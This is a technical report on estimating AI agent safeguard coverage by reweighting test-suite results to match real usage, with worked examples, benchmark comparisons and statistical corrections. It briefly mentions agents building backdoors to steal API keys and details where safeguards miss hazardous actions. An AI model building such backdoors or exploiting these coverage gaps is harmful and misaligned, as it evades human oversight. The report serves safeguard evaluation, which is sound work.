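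One of the three groups, Shao, Zhao and colleagues at Stanford, studied how much is at stake in the work people bring to Claude. For *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026), they had Claude rate 249,834 Claude.ai conversations from April and May 2026. A third of the conversations involved no task. Of the rest, they classed 44 percent as consequential, meaning that the task affects outsiders, is hard to undo or carries a high internal cost. They classed another 12 percent as high-stakes, meaning that the task is irreversible or has a major public, financial or legal impact.

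These percentages seem hard to reconcile with the 0.8 percent of tool calls that were irreversible, partly because Shao and colleagues rated whole tasks and Anthropic rated individual actions. A contract is a high-stakes task even if an agent makes dozens of harmless calls to draft it and only one to send it. Shao and colleagues' sample also excludes Claude Code and Cowork, and in a chat the user, rather than the model, usually acts on the answer.

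The study therefore can't provide hazard rates, but it roughly indicates where hazards would be serious if people gave the same work to agents. About 24 percent of conversations on legal and financial guidance were high-stakes, while academic coursework ranked lowest. Even this ranking deserves some caution, because Shao and colleagues did not report checking Claude's labels on new conversations. For each question, they compared Claude's labels with their own on ten WildChat conversations and reworded the instructions until all ten matched.

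### Faults that change the estimate

Labelling errors matter most for rare events. Suppose a classifier catches 90 percent of tasks that contain a hazardous action and wrongly flags 1 percent of the others. In software, where 0.4 percent of tasks in the example are hazardous, it would flag about 1.36 percent, more than three times the true rate. In finance, where the true rate is 3 percent, it would flag 3.67 percent. These errors would shrink the ratio of finance's hazard rate to software's from 7.5 to 2.7. Using the flagged rates would raise estimated coverage from 70 to about 76 percent.

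The analyst can undo this if a human review has established the two error rates:

true rate = (flagged rate − false-positive rate) / (detection rate − false-positive rate)

For software, this is (1.356 − 1) / (90 − 1), or 0.4 percent. The correction is sensitive to the false-positive rate. If that rate were 1.2 percent instead of 1 percent, the same flagged rate would imply less than half as many hazards.

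Free-text clusters are even less suitable for measuring hazards. Anthropic warns that Claude tends to name a problem, however minor, when asked for one, and that its instructions favour descriptions of harmful behaviour. Two runs on the same data also produce different clusters. Anthropic recommends measuring how common something is with fixed categories that include an option such as "nothing notable".

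Suppressing small clusters protects users but removes unusual deployments. The published clusters in the tool-call study omit tasks that only a few customers perform. If one hospital and two brokers let agents take serious actions, their work could be missing entirely. An analyst should keep the unpublished remainder as a separate stratum, because spreading it over the others would treat it as equally safe.

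Test traffic adds harmless actions to the usage data. The tool-call study includes a cluster of agents building hidden backdoors to steal API keys, and Anthropic believes many such cases are security evaluations. Anthropic also cannot tell whether a financial trade in the logs really took place. A company can remove known test accounts from its own data, but outsiders can't remove them from the published totals.

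The mix of tasks also changes with the date. In the June edition, Anthropic found that tax-related conversations were eight times as common on 14 April, the day before the US filing deadline, as on an average day in May. The personal share of chat and Cowork use rose from around 35 percent on weekdays to just under 50 percent at weekends. If the share of finance tasks in the example doubled to 20 percent for a month and the other strata shrank in proportion, coverage would fall from 70.0 to 66.3 percent, even though the safeguard worked as well as before on every kind of task. About 430 hazardous actions per 100,000 tasks would then get through.

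Usage data also leaves out work that people don't trust agents to do. Anthropic points out that software is comparatively easy to test and review, while checking an agent's work in law, medicine or finance can take considerable effort. A low share of hazardous work may therefore reflect users' caution, and could rise as they gain confidence. Supervision also changes with experience. New Claude Code users approved all actions automatically in about 20 percent of sessions, compared with more than 40 percent among users who had completed 750 sessions.

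### Choose a target and estimate the hazard rates

The target should depend on the decision the estimate will inform. A company deciding whether its agent may send emails without approval needs its own recent tasks. A developer who sells a safeguard to many firms needs tasks from all of them, preferably with a separate estimate for each type of customer. A regulator without access to logs could start from the Index's API data, or from employment data if the concern is work that agents may take over later.

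The period should be recent but long enough to include predictable peaks such as tax season. If a company plans to extend its agent to new work, defining a second target for that work is better than blending it with current use, because the planned mix is a forecast and has no logs to replay or review.

An analyst with access to logs can estimate λ by reviewing a random sample of tasks in each stratum and counting every attempted hazardous action, including those the safeguard stopped. If software agents attempt 4 hazardous actions per 1,000 tasks, a sample of 1,000 would give only a rough estimate, because the 95 percent interval around a count of four runs from roughly 1 to 10. Estimating the rate to within 20 percent requires about 96 hazardous actions, which means reviewing about 24,000 software tasks or 3,200 finance tasks.

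If only task shares are available, a rough estimate is still possible, because coverage depends on the relative hazard rates and not on their level. Multiplying every λ by ten leaves Σ pλc / Σ pλ unchanged. The harm rate would be ten times as high, so it does need the level. The analyst can proceed as follows:

1. Convert the published shares to shares of tasks, and keep an "other" stratum for whatever the provider suppressed.
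2. Set the hazard rate in one stratum to 1 and estimate the others relative to it. For each stratum, ask how many irreversible or otherwise harmful actions a typical task offers and how often an agent would take one without authorisation. Incident reports and a small review of logs from a willing company are better evidence than opinion alone. In the example, the correct ratios are 1 for software, 2 for office work, 5 for customer messages and 7.5 for finance.
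3. To estimate the harm rate as well, find an overall hazard rate from an audit or a comparable deployment. The average of the example's ratios, weighted by task shares, is 2.65. If an audit finds 10.6 hazardous actions per 1,000 tasks overall, the rate for software is 10.6 / 2.65 = 4 per 1,000, and the other rates follow from the ratios.
4. Repeat the calculation with the least certain ratios halved and doubled. With the example's true coverage in each stratum, halving the ratios for customer messages and finance gives 74.6 percent overall, and doubling them gives 66.2 percent. An analyst who has only guessed at these ratios should report that range instead of a single figure.

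## Compare the test suite with real use

After choosing a target and estimating its shares, the analyst checks how far the test suite departs from it. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) uses the term "distributional validity" for how well test inputs represent the inputs the system will receive in deployment. To assess this, the analyst classifies suite tasks and real tasks using the same categories, labels both for gradeability and kind of action, checks some labels by hand, and compares the shares.

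### Sort and label the tasks

The same person or model should label both sets of tasks with the same instructions, ideally without knowing which set a task came from. Otherwise a difference in labelling can be mistaken for a difference in the work itself. The strata chosen for the target can serve as the task categories, and each task then needs two labels in addition to its stratum.

| Request | Kind of work | Gradeable? | Most serious action available |
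|---|---|---|---|
| Fix a bug in a copy of the code | Software | Yes | An edit that the user can undo |
| Release the fix on a live shop's website | Software | No, because customers may order before anyone can reset it | Change to a live system |
| Find mismatches between two ledgers | Finance | Yes | An edit that the user can undo |
| Chase a client for an overdue invoice | Finance | No, because the client's reply decides the result | Message to an outsider |

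To label gradeability, the labeller can check whether the task meets the four conditions for automatic grading (end state, accepted result, reset and outside people). The label should describe the request as the user made it, since a builder could rework many ungradeable requests into gradeable ones. To label the kind of action, the labeller records the most serious action the task gives the agent a chance to take. In a suite, that is the action the sandbox imitates.

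*What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink, 2026) offers a template for labelling tasks at scale. The study used an AI model to rate 17,951 O*NET tasks for how feasible it would be to train AI on them by trial and reward. The model first ruled out physical work, then scored each remaining task from 1 to 10 on eight properties, including how reliably a result can be verified, whether software can simulate the setting, and whether a grader can inspect the output. The instructions included the occupation because the same task can differ between jobs. Drafting correspondence, for example, is routine for a legal secretary but can be high-stakes for a chief executive.

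They average the eight scores, but that step does not carry over because it lets easy access to software tools make up for a result that nobody can verify. In a test suite, failing one condition is enough to exclude a task, so the label should be "gradeable" only if the task meets all four conditions.

The share of gradeable tasks also depends heavily on the rule for what counts as gradeable. In *Self-Building Benchmarks*, del Rio-Chanona and Einsiedler (2025) looked for tasks on which a model could take an automatically scored exam using only text and no tools. Of 2,058 core tasks in business, management and computing occupations, 149 (7 percent) qualified. The share would presumably be much higher for agents, which have tools. Any report of such a share should therefore state the rule alongside it.

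### Check the labels by hand

*Working with AI* (2025) shows a simple way to check a model's labels. GPT-5 labelled 18,796 O*NET tasks by whether they require touching or moving objects or people, and two human annotators labelled a random 200 of them. One annotator agreed with the model on 183 tasks and the other on 184, while the annotators agreed with each other on 181. The agreement between annotators helps show whether disagreements with the model come from its mistakes or from an ambiguous question. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance, was 0.82 and 0.84 between the model and the annotators and 0.80 between the annotators. Gradeability is harder to judge than physical contact, so agreement will probably be lower.

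A purely random sample will contain few tasks from rare categories. Drawing a fixed number, perhaps 50, from each combination of stratum and gradeability label works better. In the invented example, four kinds of work and two gradeability labels would require 400 tasks.

A second model can reveal unstable labels but cannot replace human labelers. When Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink repeated their scoring with two other models, the scores for individual tasks correlated at 0.87 to 0.90. But one of those models produced an average score of 33.1 across occupations, compared with 29.0 for the main model. Two models can therefore rank tasks similarly but label different numbers of them as gradeable, and the comparison depends on that number. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink also cite an experiment in which three models applied the same rubric to O*NET tasks and agreed on only 57 to 73 percent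 of labels.

### Measure the distance

Two simple measures are enough to compare a category's share of the suite, s, with its share of the target, t.

share ratio = s / t

total variation distance = ½ Σ |s − t|

A share ratio above 1 means the suite has too much of a category, and a ratio below 1 means too little. The total variation distance summarises the difference across all categories in one number. It is 0 if the two mixes are identical and 1 if they have no category in common. It also equals the share of suite cases that a builder would have to replace with cases from other categories to match the target.

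Each of the 1,000 cases in the example's suite has one hazardous action, so the suite's shares can be compared with those of either real tasks or real hazardous actions.

| Kind of work | Suite share | Ratio to share of tasks | Ratio to share of hazardous actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 70% | 1.40 | 3.71 |
| Office work | 15% | 0.75 | 0.99 |
| Customer messages | 10% | 0.50 | 0.27 |
| Finance | 5% | 0.50 | 0.18 |
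| Total variation distance | | 0.20 | 0.51 |

The builder would have to replace a fifth of the suite if the comparison counts tasks, and about half if it counts hazardous actions. Safeguard coverage is a share of hazardous actions, so the second comparison is the relevant one.

The distance also limits how much the mix can distort the reported figure. The most it can distort it is the distance multiplied by the gap between the highest and lowest category coverage. In the example, coverage on gradeable tasks ranges from 70 to 95 percent, so the limit is 0.51 × 25, or about 12.8 points. The mix accounts for 10.0 points. An analyst who used the distance for tasks would have set the limit at 5 points, half the true distortion. If the safeguard did equally well in every category, the mix would cause no distortion at any distance. The limit covers only the mix of gradeable work and does not account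 for how the safeguard performs on ungradeable tasks.

Small samples make the distance look larger than it is. If real work were spread evenly across 55 categories, a random sample of 100 tasks would differ from it by an average distance of about 0.29 by chance alone. With 1,000 tasks, the average would be about 0.09. An analyst should therefore calculate the distance expected by chance before concluding that a suite is unrepresentative, especially when the classification has many categories.

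### What 43 benchmarks contain

The study *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* makes this kind of comparison for agent benchmarks in general. It compares 43 benchmarks, containing 72,342 tasks, with employment and pay across 1,016 US occupations. The Carnegie Mellon and Stanford researchers used GPT-5 to map tasks to two classifications built from O*NET, one by work domain and one by skill. A task could map to several categories in each.

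To save money, the researchers mapped a sample of 10,288 tasks. For large benchmarks, they drew batches of five until new batches added almost no new categories. ColBench, for example, contributed 860 of its 20,020 tasks, while many small benchmarks were included in full. The resulting shares give small benchmarks more weight than a count of all tasks would.

In the hand check, two annotators reviewed the mappings of 90 tasks. Agreement was 90.9 percent for domains and 89.3 percent for skills. The appendix describes a different check, where three graduate students reviewed 20 tasks from each benchmark and agreed with the model 92 and 93 percent of the time. Either way, agreement is about 90 percent, which is enough to establish that computing dominates. It supports the smallest shares less strongly, because a random 90 tasks would probably include about one management task and no legal ones.

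The benchmarks' category coverage, 56.5 percent of work domains and 85.4 percent of skills, looks much better than the shares do. Most of the benchmark effort goes to computing and mathematics. Three other fields get very little, even though much of their work is digital:

| Field | Share of benchmark examples | Share of work that is digital |
|---|---|---|
| Management | 1.4% | 88% |
| Architecture and engineering | 0.7% | 71% |
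| Legal | 0.3% | 70% |

These percentages are out of 19,179 examples. That total is larger than the number of sampled tasks, presumably because it counts a task once for each domain it maps to. Legal work's 0.3 percent is about 60 examples across all 43 benchmarks, yet category coverage gives legal work the same weight as computing.

Benchmarks also cover skills unevenly. They concentrate on getting information and working with computers, which the study puts at less than 5 percent of employment, although its own figures of 3.1 and 2.4 percent add up to 5.5. They give minimal attention to interacting with others. This may be the most important gap for safeguards, since messages to other people are often irreversible.

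### Whether easy grading explains the gap

The researchers attribute the imbalance to builders favouring fields where tasks are easy to describe and results are easy to verify. *Evaluating LLM Metrics Through Real-World Capabilities* (2025) similarly argues that, in language-model benchmarks generally, tasks that are easier to score automatically cover only a narrow part of everyday use.

The data fit this explanation but don't test it, because the study counts the benchmark examples in each field without measuring how easy the field's work is to verify. To test it, researchers could label real tasks in each field for gradeability and check whether fields with more gradeable work also have more benchmark tasks.

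The scores from Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink allow a rough version of that test. Computing and mathematics score highest, at 56.1 out of 100, but office and administrative work scores 53.2 and business and finance 50.4. If ease of grading were the main cause, office work should be almost as common in benchmarks as computing. This comparison is only suggestive, because the scores combine eight properties and count physical tasks as zero, but it is a reason to look for other causes.

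Benchmark builders may choose tasks because they are familiar. *TheAgentCompany* (2024), a benchmark set in a simulated software company, notes that some earlier builders chose tasks by reviewing their own research team's activity, which biased the tasks towards what matters to computer science academics. Builders may also choose coding tasks because public code projects come with thousands of recorded bugs and ready-made tests. Those tests also make coding tasks easier to grade, but the large supply of material would favour coding even if other fields were just as easy to grade.

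The estimate depends on why builders skipped office work. If they skipped it because they didn't know it well, many of the missing tasks are gradeable, and a developer can add them to the suite. If they skipped it because no program could grade it, new gradeable tasks will not represent the missing ones. Builders' published admission rules show that they do exclude tasks a program can't grade, but nobody has measured how much of the imbalance this causes.

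### The verdict depends on the target

Employment is only one possible target for comparison. A suite can differ greatly from the labour market but still resemble what agents do now, as it might if half of its tasks were computing tasks.

| Target | Computing's share of the target | Share ratio |
|---|---|---|
| US employment, according to Anthropic (2026) | 4% | 12.5 |
| US employment, according to *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* | 7.6% | 6.6 |
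| Use of Claude | about 30% | 1.7 |
| Agents' tool calls | nearly 50% | about 1 |

The suite has over six times too much computing when compared with employment, but about the right amount when compared with tool calls. Employment suits a question about work that agents may take over later. Tool calls are closer to the current activity that a safeguard has to handle, although they overstate coding's share of tasks.

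The two employment figures differ by almost a factor of two, even though both rest on US government data. Double counting may partly explain this. O*NET splits some occupations more finely than the government's employment and wage statistics do. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) used 831 occupations from those statistics, compared with 1,016 in the benchmark study. If several O*NET occupations share one employment figure and the benchmark study added that figure each time, it counted the same workers more than once. Anthropic's 4 percent is probably more reliable because it uses the statistics' broad occupational groups. With either figure, computing is heavily over-represented relative to its share of employment.

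The choice of target makes less difference for management. According to Anthropic, management makes up 7 percent of employment and 4 percent of Claude sessions. It makes up 1.4 percent of benchmark examples, so its share ratio is 0.2 against employment and 0.35 against Claude use. Because management is underrepresented against both targets, it is a good place to add tests first.

A developer whose suite includes planted attacks should compare those cases with observed attacks and the remaining cases with ordinary use. The distance between planted attacks and ordinary use doesn't show how well the planted attacks represent real attackers.

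### What broad categories hide

A comparison that treats all computing tasks as one category can miss differences between two sets of tasks, even if both have the same share of computing. *TerminalWorld* (2026) compares 1,530 command-line tasks drawn from real-world operations with 241 from Terminal-Bench. It finds that Terminal-Bench badly under-represents three kinds of work that are routine for developers: managing containers (packaged applications), running the pipelines that test and release software, and managing cloud infrastructure. Mistakes in this work can affect a live service.

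Occupation labels don't show what an agent could damage either. *Designing Benchmarks for Knowledge Work* (Hua, Na and colleagues, 2026) argues that such labels are too coarse and proposes 18 work activities that recur across occupations. Some of these are closer to what a safeguard has to judge. "Representation", for example, means speaking or acting on behalf of a client or organisation in any field. But "record-keeping" covers both looking up a record and overwriting it, so tasks still need the separate label for kind of action.

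Hua and colleagues also recommend that benchmark builders report the activity, the setting, the required work product, and the part of that product that the score covers. The setting includes where a task begins and ends, which is particularly useful for assessing safeguards. In one of their examples, from the software benchmark APEX-SWE, the task ends before deployment. In another, from GDPval, the agent produces a risk-assessment tool for grant applications, but the task ends before anyone uses it to review a grant. Both tasks stop before the step where a mistake would affect other people.

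Tests can leave much of the required product unchecked. Hua and colleagues audited the tests for all 25 public APEX-SWE tasks of one type, in which the agent connects business and cloud services. In 13 of them, an agent's output could alter or omit source data and still pass every test. One task requires a script that uploads a file of user records, and a version that scrambled every email address passed all six tests. A task like this can be labeled "gradeable" even though its grading program would not detect corrupted records. For safeguard testing, the label should also depend on whether the program would detect the hazardous action.

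Splitting categories can raise the total variation distance but never lower it. In the example, splitting each kind of work into gradeable and ungradeable tasks raises the distance between the suite and real hazardous actions from 0.51 to 0.66. The suite has no ungradeable cases, while 666 of the 1,060 real hazardous actions occur in ungradeable tasks. Even if such a suite matched the four kinds of work perfectly, its distance after the split would be 0.63. A low distance between broad categories is therefore weak evidence that a suite resembles real use.

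### Whether breadth costs automatic grading

Some recent suites aim to cover a much wider range of work. *Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han et al., 2026) sorts digital work into 55 fields and counts how many each benchmark reaches.

| Benchmark | Fields reached, out of 55 | Grading |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | 5 | Automatic |
| Terminal-Bench 2 | 6 | Automatic |
| Remote Labor Index (freelance projects) | 14 | Human experts |
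| GDPval | 16 | Human experts |
| Agents' Last Exam | 55 | Automatic |

GDPval gave up automatic grading to cover a wider range of work. Its 1,320 tasks come from professionals in 44 occupations, and for the 220 public tasks, experts compare an AI model's work with a professional's without knowing which is which. Each comparison takes over an hour on average. Patwardhan and colleagues also built an experimental automatic grader, which agreed with the experts 66 percent of the time. The experts agreed with each other 71 percent of the time, so some of the grader's disagreement comes from work that experts also judge differently.

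GDPval uses human graders but still omits some of the tasks that automatic grading leaves out. It excludes tasks that require communication between people, proprietary software or access to personally identifiable information, and it presents each request in full in a single prompt. The refund negotiation would also be out of scope here, even with experts available to judge it.

Agents' Last Exam kept automatic grading and changed the tasks instead. Its builders worked with more than 250 experts and accepted only tasks whose results could be verified. For example, they consider "Design an RPG game with monsters" unsuitable because it has no objective target, but they allow rebuilding an existing game because a program can compare the copy with the original. They reject any task that can only be graded by asking an AI model whether the result looks right, and rework it until there is something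 to check. A minority of tasks still use an AI judge, which answers narrow yes-or-no questions.

The suite shows that at least some tasks in each of the 55 fields can be graded automatically, but not that those tasks resemble the rest of the field's work. Sun and colleagues designed the classification themselves and then found tasks for every field in it, so full coverage was a goal of the design. Coverage also depends on the classification used. GDPval reaches 29 percent of these fields but 47.8 percent of the job families in the other study.

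Neither suite adds much variety in the kinds of action an agent takes, and that variety matters most for safeguards. GDPval's tasks are to produce documents, spreadsheets and similar products. In Agents' Last Exam, the agent works on a virtual machine and can write only to an output folder, which is sensible for a capability test but leaves few chances to damage anything. A developer could use either suite to add more legal or financial work to safeguard tests. But neither would supply the missing cases for the example's customer messages, where four fifths of hazardous actions occur in ungradeable tasks.

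## Reweight the test results to real use

The example's test suite has far too many software cases and too few from customer messages and finance. A developer can correct this without running new tests by weighting each stratum's results by its share of real use. This removes only the inflation caused by the mix of strata. The right way to reweight depends on how much the developer knows about the target population.

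### Post-stratification

Post-stratification suits a developer who knows every stratum's share of the target. Pollsters use it when, for instance, a sample contains too many pensioners. It takes three steps:

1. Measure coverage separately in each stratum of the suite.
2. Find each stratum's share of the hazardous actions in the target population (w).
3. Multiply the two and add up the results.

| Kind of work | Suite cases | Coverage in the suite | Share of real hazardous actions | Contribution | Weight per case |
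|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 700 | 95% | 18.9% | 17.9 | 0.27 |
| Office work | 150 | 90% | 15.1% | 13.6 | 1.01 |
| Customer messages | 100 | 80% | 37.7% | 30.2 | 3.77 |
| Finance | 50 | 70% | 28.3% | 19.8 | 5.66 |
| All work | 1,000 | 91.5% | 100% | 81.5 | |

The estimate falls from 91.5 to 81.5 percent. Weighting each case by its stratum's share of the target divided by that stratum's share of the suite gives the same result. The last column shows these weights, which make one finance case count as much as 21 software cases.

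Weighting by task shares instead would give 88.5 percent, which is too high because it ignores the differences in hazard rates. The developer has to supply those rates because every case in the example's suite contains one hazardous action by design. Task shares do work for a suite of ordinary tasks in which the agent sometimes attempts something hazardous on its own. The developer weights each task by its share, then divides the weighted number of hazardous actions stopped by the weighted number attempted. These counts reflect the hazard rates as long as the agent misbehaves as often in the suite as in real use.

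### Raking

A developer often knows several one-way totals but not how they combine. For example, it might know from an incident log what share of hazardous actions arose in coding, and from a separate audit what share took effect outside the company, but not how many fall into both groups. Raking adjusts the weights to match one total, then the other, and repeats until the weights match both.

Take a separate suite of 200 cases. Suppose that half of real hazardous actions arise in coding and 60 percent take effect outside the company. The weighted number of cases changes as follows:

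| Type of case | Suite | After matching the kind of work | After matching where it takes effect | After many rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, inside | 120 | 85.7 | 57.6 | 66 |
| Coding, outside | 20 | 14.3 | 21.2 | 34 |
| Other work, inside | 20 | 33.3 | 22.4 | 14 |
| Other work, outside | 40 | 66.7 | 98.8 | 86 |

Reweighting to match where the actions take effect disturbs the match on kind of work, so the process needs several rounds. In the last column, coding totals 100 of 200 and outside actions total 120, as required.

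Raking estimates the unknown share of each combination by keeping the suite's pattern, in which coding actions mostly take effect inside the company. If that pattern is wrong, the coverage estimate may be too. Suppose the safeguard stops 90 percent of hazardous actions in every cell except coding actions that take effect outside the company, where it stops 50 percent. Raking puts that cell at 17 percent of the total and estimates coverage at 83.2 percent. If the cell's true share is 30 percent, which the same one-way totals allow, real coverage is 78 percent. The error disappears if each factor lowers coverage by a fixed amount regardless of the other, because average coverage then depends only on the one-way totals.

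### Density-ratio weights

Some differences between tasks, such as how many tools the agent can use or how long it has been working, do not fit into a table of categories. A density ratio handles these by weighting each suite case by how common similar cases are in the target divided by how common they are in the suite. If the only features are a few categories, this is the same as post-stratification.

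Developers usually estimate the ratio by training a classifier to tell real cases from suite cases. If r is the classifier's probability that a given suite case is real, then

weight = r / (1 − r) × (number of suite cases / number of real cases)

With 1,000 suite cases and 4,000 real hazardous actions, a suite case that the classifier rates 95 percent likely to be real gets a weight of (0.95/0.05) × (1,000/4,000) = 4.75. One that it rates 50 percent likely gets a weight of 0.25.

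If the logs contain tasks but nobody has identified the hazardous actions in them, the developer must multiply each task-based ratio by an estimated hazard rate. Shi, Liu and Zhou (2026), in *Inferential Evaluation of Surrogate-Derived Models under Covariate Shift*, use a formula of this form to transfer a model's true-positive rate from one population to another. The true-positive rate is the share of real positives that a model flags, so it has the same structure as safeguard coverage. Their formula weights each case in the new population by its probability of being positive. They tested the method on chatbot comparisons and income data, not on agents.

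A classifier can also learn differences that have nothing to do with safety. If every account in the suite is called "test_user", the classifier can separate the two sets perfectly by that name, which makes the weights useless. The developer should remove such clues and keep only features that could plausibly affect whether the safeguard works.

### Which method to use

Post-stratification is the best choice when the developer knows the full table and every cell has enough suite cases. Raking is for separate totals from separate sources. Density ratios make sense when many features are relevant and the developer has individual records of real use. Outsiders who rely on published shares seldom have such records, so they usually have to use one of the other two methods.

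Survey research gives little reason to expect a more complicated method to do better. Pew Research Center's *Weighting Online Opt In Samples* (2018) compared raking, matching and propensity weighting (a close relative of density-ratio weighting) on over 30,000 interviews with members of online panels. Propensity weighting was never more effective than raking. With demographic variables alone, both had an estimated bias of 7.7 points. Adding political variables reduced the bias of propensity weighting to between 6.4 and 6.7 points. For a safeguard, too, recording another relevant feature, such as whether a message leaves the company, would probably help more than switching methods.

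### What reweighting costs in precision

Reweighting makes the estimate depend heavily on a few cases. The 50 finance cases are 5 percent of the suite but carry 28 percent of the weight. One more missed finance case lowers the estimate by 0.57 points, compared with 0.03 points for one more missed software case.

Kish's effective sample size, named after the statistician Leslie Kish, measures this loss. Healthcare Economist describes it as the approximate size of an equal-probability sample that would be as precise as the weighted one:

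effective sample size = (Σ weight)² / Σ weight²

In the example, the weights add up to 1,000 and their squares to about 3,229, so the effective size is 1,000,000 / 3,229, or about 310. The developer's 1,000 weighted cases therefore give about the same precision as 310 equally weighted ones.

The formula is an approximation. Kalton, Brick and Lê, in *Estimating components of design effects for use in sample design*, treat unequal weights as one of several components of the design effect, the factor by which a survey's design multiplies the variance of its results. Kish's formula looks only at the weights. With 310 cases it implies a standard error of about 2.2 points. The exact calculation adds up the uncertainty of each stratum:

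standard error = √ Σ w²c₁(1 − c₁)/n

where n is the number of suite cases in the stratum. This gives 2.4 points, compared with 0.9 before reweighting. It is higher than Kish's figure because the cases with the largest weights also have the least predictable results.

The 95 percent interval now runs from about 77 to 86 percent. It still excludes the example's real coverage of 70.0 percent because it reflects only chance variation among suite cases, not the effect of ungradeable tasks. It also leaves out errors in w. To see how much those errors could matter, the developer can calculate how much the weights would have to change to alter a decision. If the company requires 80 percent coverage, moving 6 percent of all hazardous actions from software to finance would lower the estimate to that level.

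Whether new cases restore precision depends on their type. Adding 200 customer-message cases and 200 finance cases would cut the standard error to 1.3 points, while adding 400 more software cases would leave it at 2.4.

### Two assumptions that gradeability breaks

Reweighting gives the right answer only if two assumptions hold. The first is overlap, meaning that every stratum of the target also appears in the suite. The second is equal coverage within strata, meaning that the safeguard does as well on a stratum's untested tasks as on its tested ones.

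A stratum with no test cases breaks overlap, because reweighting has no results there to weight. If the developer sorts tasks by gradeability as well as kind of work, four of the example's eight strata have no test cases, and those four contain most of the hazardous actions in real use.

If the developer sorts tasks only by kind of work, all four strata contain test cases. But reweighting assumes equal coverage of gradeable and ungradeable tasks within each stratum, and the safeguard does worse on the ungradeable ones in all four. The reweighted estimate is therefore still 11.5 points too high.

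Ulichney and Coston (2026), in *Beyond the Training Distribution*, show the same dilemma in hospital data. They estimate how well a prediction model from one hospital would work in another when doctors have ordered the relevant laboratory test for only some patients. Their simplest formula multiplies two weights. One is a density ratio between the hospitals, and the other is one divided by a patient's chance of being tested. A patient with a 25 percent chance of a test therefore counts four times, standing in for three similar patients who were not tested. (Their preferred estimator adds a model of the expected error, which makes it less sensitive to mistakes in the weights.)

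Reweighting requires every type of patient to have some chance of being tested. An ungradeable task has no chance of an automatic grade, so if gradeability is one of the recorded features, the formula divides by zero. If gradeability isn't recorded, the formula works only if which tasks get graded is effectively random among tasks with the same recorded features. When Ulichney and Coston simulated a hidden factor that affected both testing and outcomes, every method they tried, including their own, became more biased as the factor grew stronger.

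Truong, Fogliato and colleagues (2025) faced an easier version of this problem in *Persona-Augmented Benchmarking*. They used AI models to rewrite benchmark questions in different styles, and an automatic filter dropped rewrites that had lost necessary information. To correct for the dropped rewrites, they sorted the original questions into ten groups by difficulty and used post-stratification to restore the original mix of difficulty. They could do this because models had already answered the original version of every dropped question. A safeguard developer has no such results for tasks that were left out of the suite, such as a refund negotiation.

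Finer strata make it more plausible that tested and untested tasks in the same stratum have equal coverage, but less plausible that every stratum contains tested tasks (overlap). Suppose the developer divides customer messages into template replies and negotiations, and all 100 suite cases are template replies. The tested and untested tasks among template replies are now much more alike, but the negotiation stratum has no test cases. The division is still worthwhile because it reveals a gap that the broader category hid. The developer can then report negotiations separately and give upper and lower bounds on their coverage, instead of assuming it is 80 percent.

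Even strata that aren't empty can also have too few cases for a reliable estimate. Dividing cases by four kinds of work, three kinds of action and two levels of supervision makes 24 strata. The 50 finance cases would be spread over six of them, or about eight cases each. With 70 percent coverage, the standard error in a stratum of eight cases is 16 percentage points.

### Merging, trimming and partial pooling

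Statisticians have several remedies for thin strata. All of them accept some bias in exchange for less random error.

Merging combines a thin stratum with a similar one. If the developer merges customer messages with finance, the estimate rises to 82.1 percent, because the ratio of customer-message to finance cases is 2:1 in the suite, while the ratio of hazardous actions in real use is only 4:3. Merging finance with software instead would give 87.8 percent and undo most of the correction. The developer should therefore merge strata where it expects similar coverage, and it is safer to choose them before seeing the results.

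Trimming caps the largest weights. With a cap of 3, the effective sample size rises from 310 to about 400. But the cap reduces the weight on customer messages and finance, where the safeguard is weakest, so the estimate moves back towards the reported figure.

Partial pooling keeps the strata but pulls each one's coverage towards a common average, most strongly for strata with few cases. A simple version adds 20 imaginary cases to each stratum, with coverage equal to the average of the four strata (83.75 percent). Coverage in finance then rises from 70 to 73.9 percent, while software barely changes. This is sensible if the low result in finance might be bad luck, but it hides a real weakness if finance is harder.

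The table compares the remedies in the example. Total error is the square root of the sum of the squared bias and the squared standard error. It is measured from 81.5 percent, the figure that perfect reweighting of gradeable tasks would give.

| Method | Estimate | Standard error | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain post-stratification | 81.5% | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| Merge customer messages and finance | 82.1% | 2.3 | 2.4 |
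| Cap weights at 3 | 83.6% | 2.0 | 2.9 |
| Partial pooling | 82.7% | 2.2 | 2.5 |

None of the remedies improves on plain post-stratification here, and all of them make the safeguard look better. With only 200 cases in the same proportions, trimming and partial pooling would each have a total error of about 5.0 points, against 5.4 for the plain method, so they are worth considering for small suites. A developer who uses either one should report the plain estimate next to the adjusted one.

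### Precedents in AI evaluation

No published study appears to have reweighted a safeguard's coverage to match how agents are really used. The closest precedents reweight other scores, and only one of them involves agents.

Huang (2026), in *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?*, recalculated the scores of 134 entries on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified. Its 500 tasks come unevenly from 12 software projects, and Huang gave each project equal weight. Scores moved by up to 12.0 points, but among the 45 possible pairs of top-ten entries, 39 comparisons were too close or too uncertain to name a winner. In AgentRewardBench, a collection of web-agent runs, one agent had no runs in one of the four task groups, so Huang had to drop that group from the comparison of all agents. The study shows that the mix of tasks can matter a lot for agents' scores, but its equal weights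 do not describe real use.

*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, a January 2026 review of 210 safety benchmarks by Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, does use data on real use. It multiplies a model's failure rate in each category of harmful request by that category's share of real queries. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) proposes a similar adjustment for benchmark scores in general, with weights from usage logs. Yu and colleagues took failure rates from the AIR 2024 benchmark and query shares from the public chat log WildChat. Their results for the model Claude 3 Haiku were:

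| Category | Refusal rate | Share of queries | Expected failures per 100,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 80.6% | 5.93% | 1,150 |
| Violence and extremism | 84.8% | 0.79% | 120 |
| Hate and toxicity | 95.1% | 0.14% | 7 |
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 0.05% | 1 |

(The paper's main text swaps the refusal rates and results for sexual content and violence. These figures come from its appendix, where the arithmetic works.)

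The first two refusal rates are close, but the expected failures differ almost tenfold. The overall refusal rate is 89.6 percent as a plain average of the four categories and 81.5 percent when weighted by query share. The 81.5 percent figure matches the invented example by coincidence.

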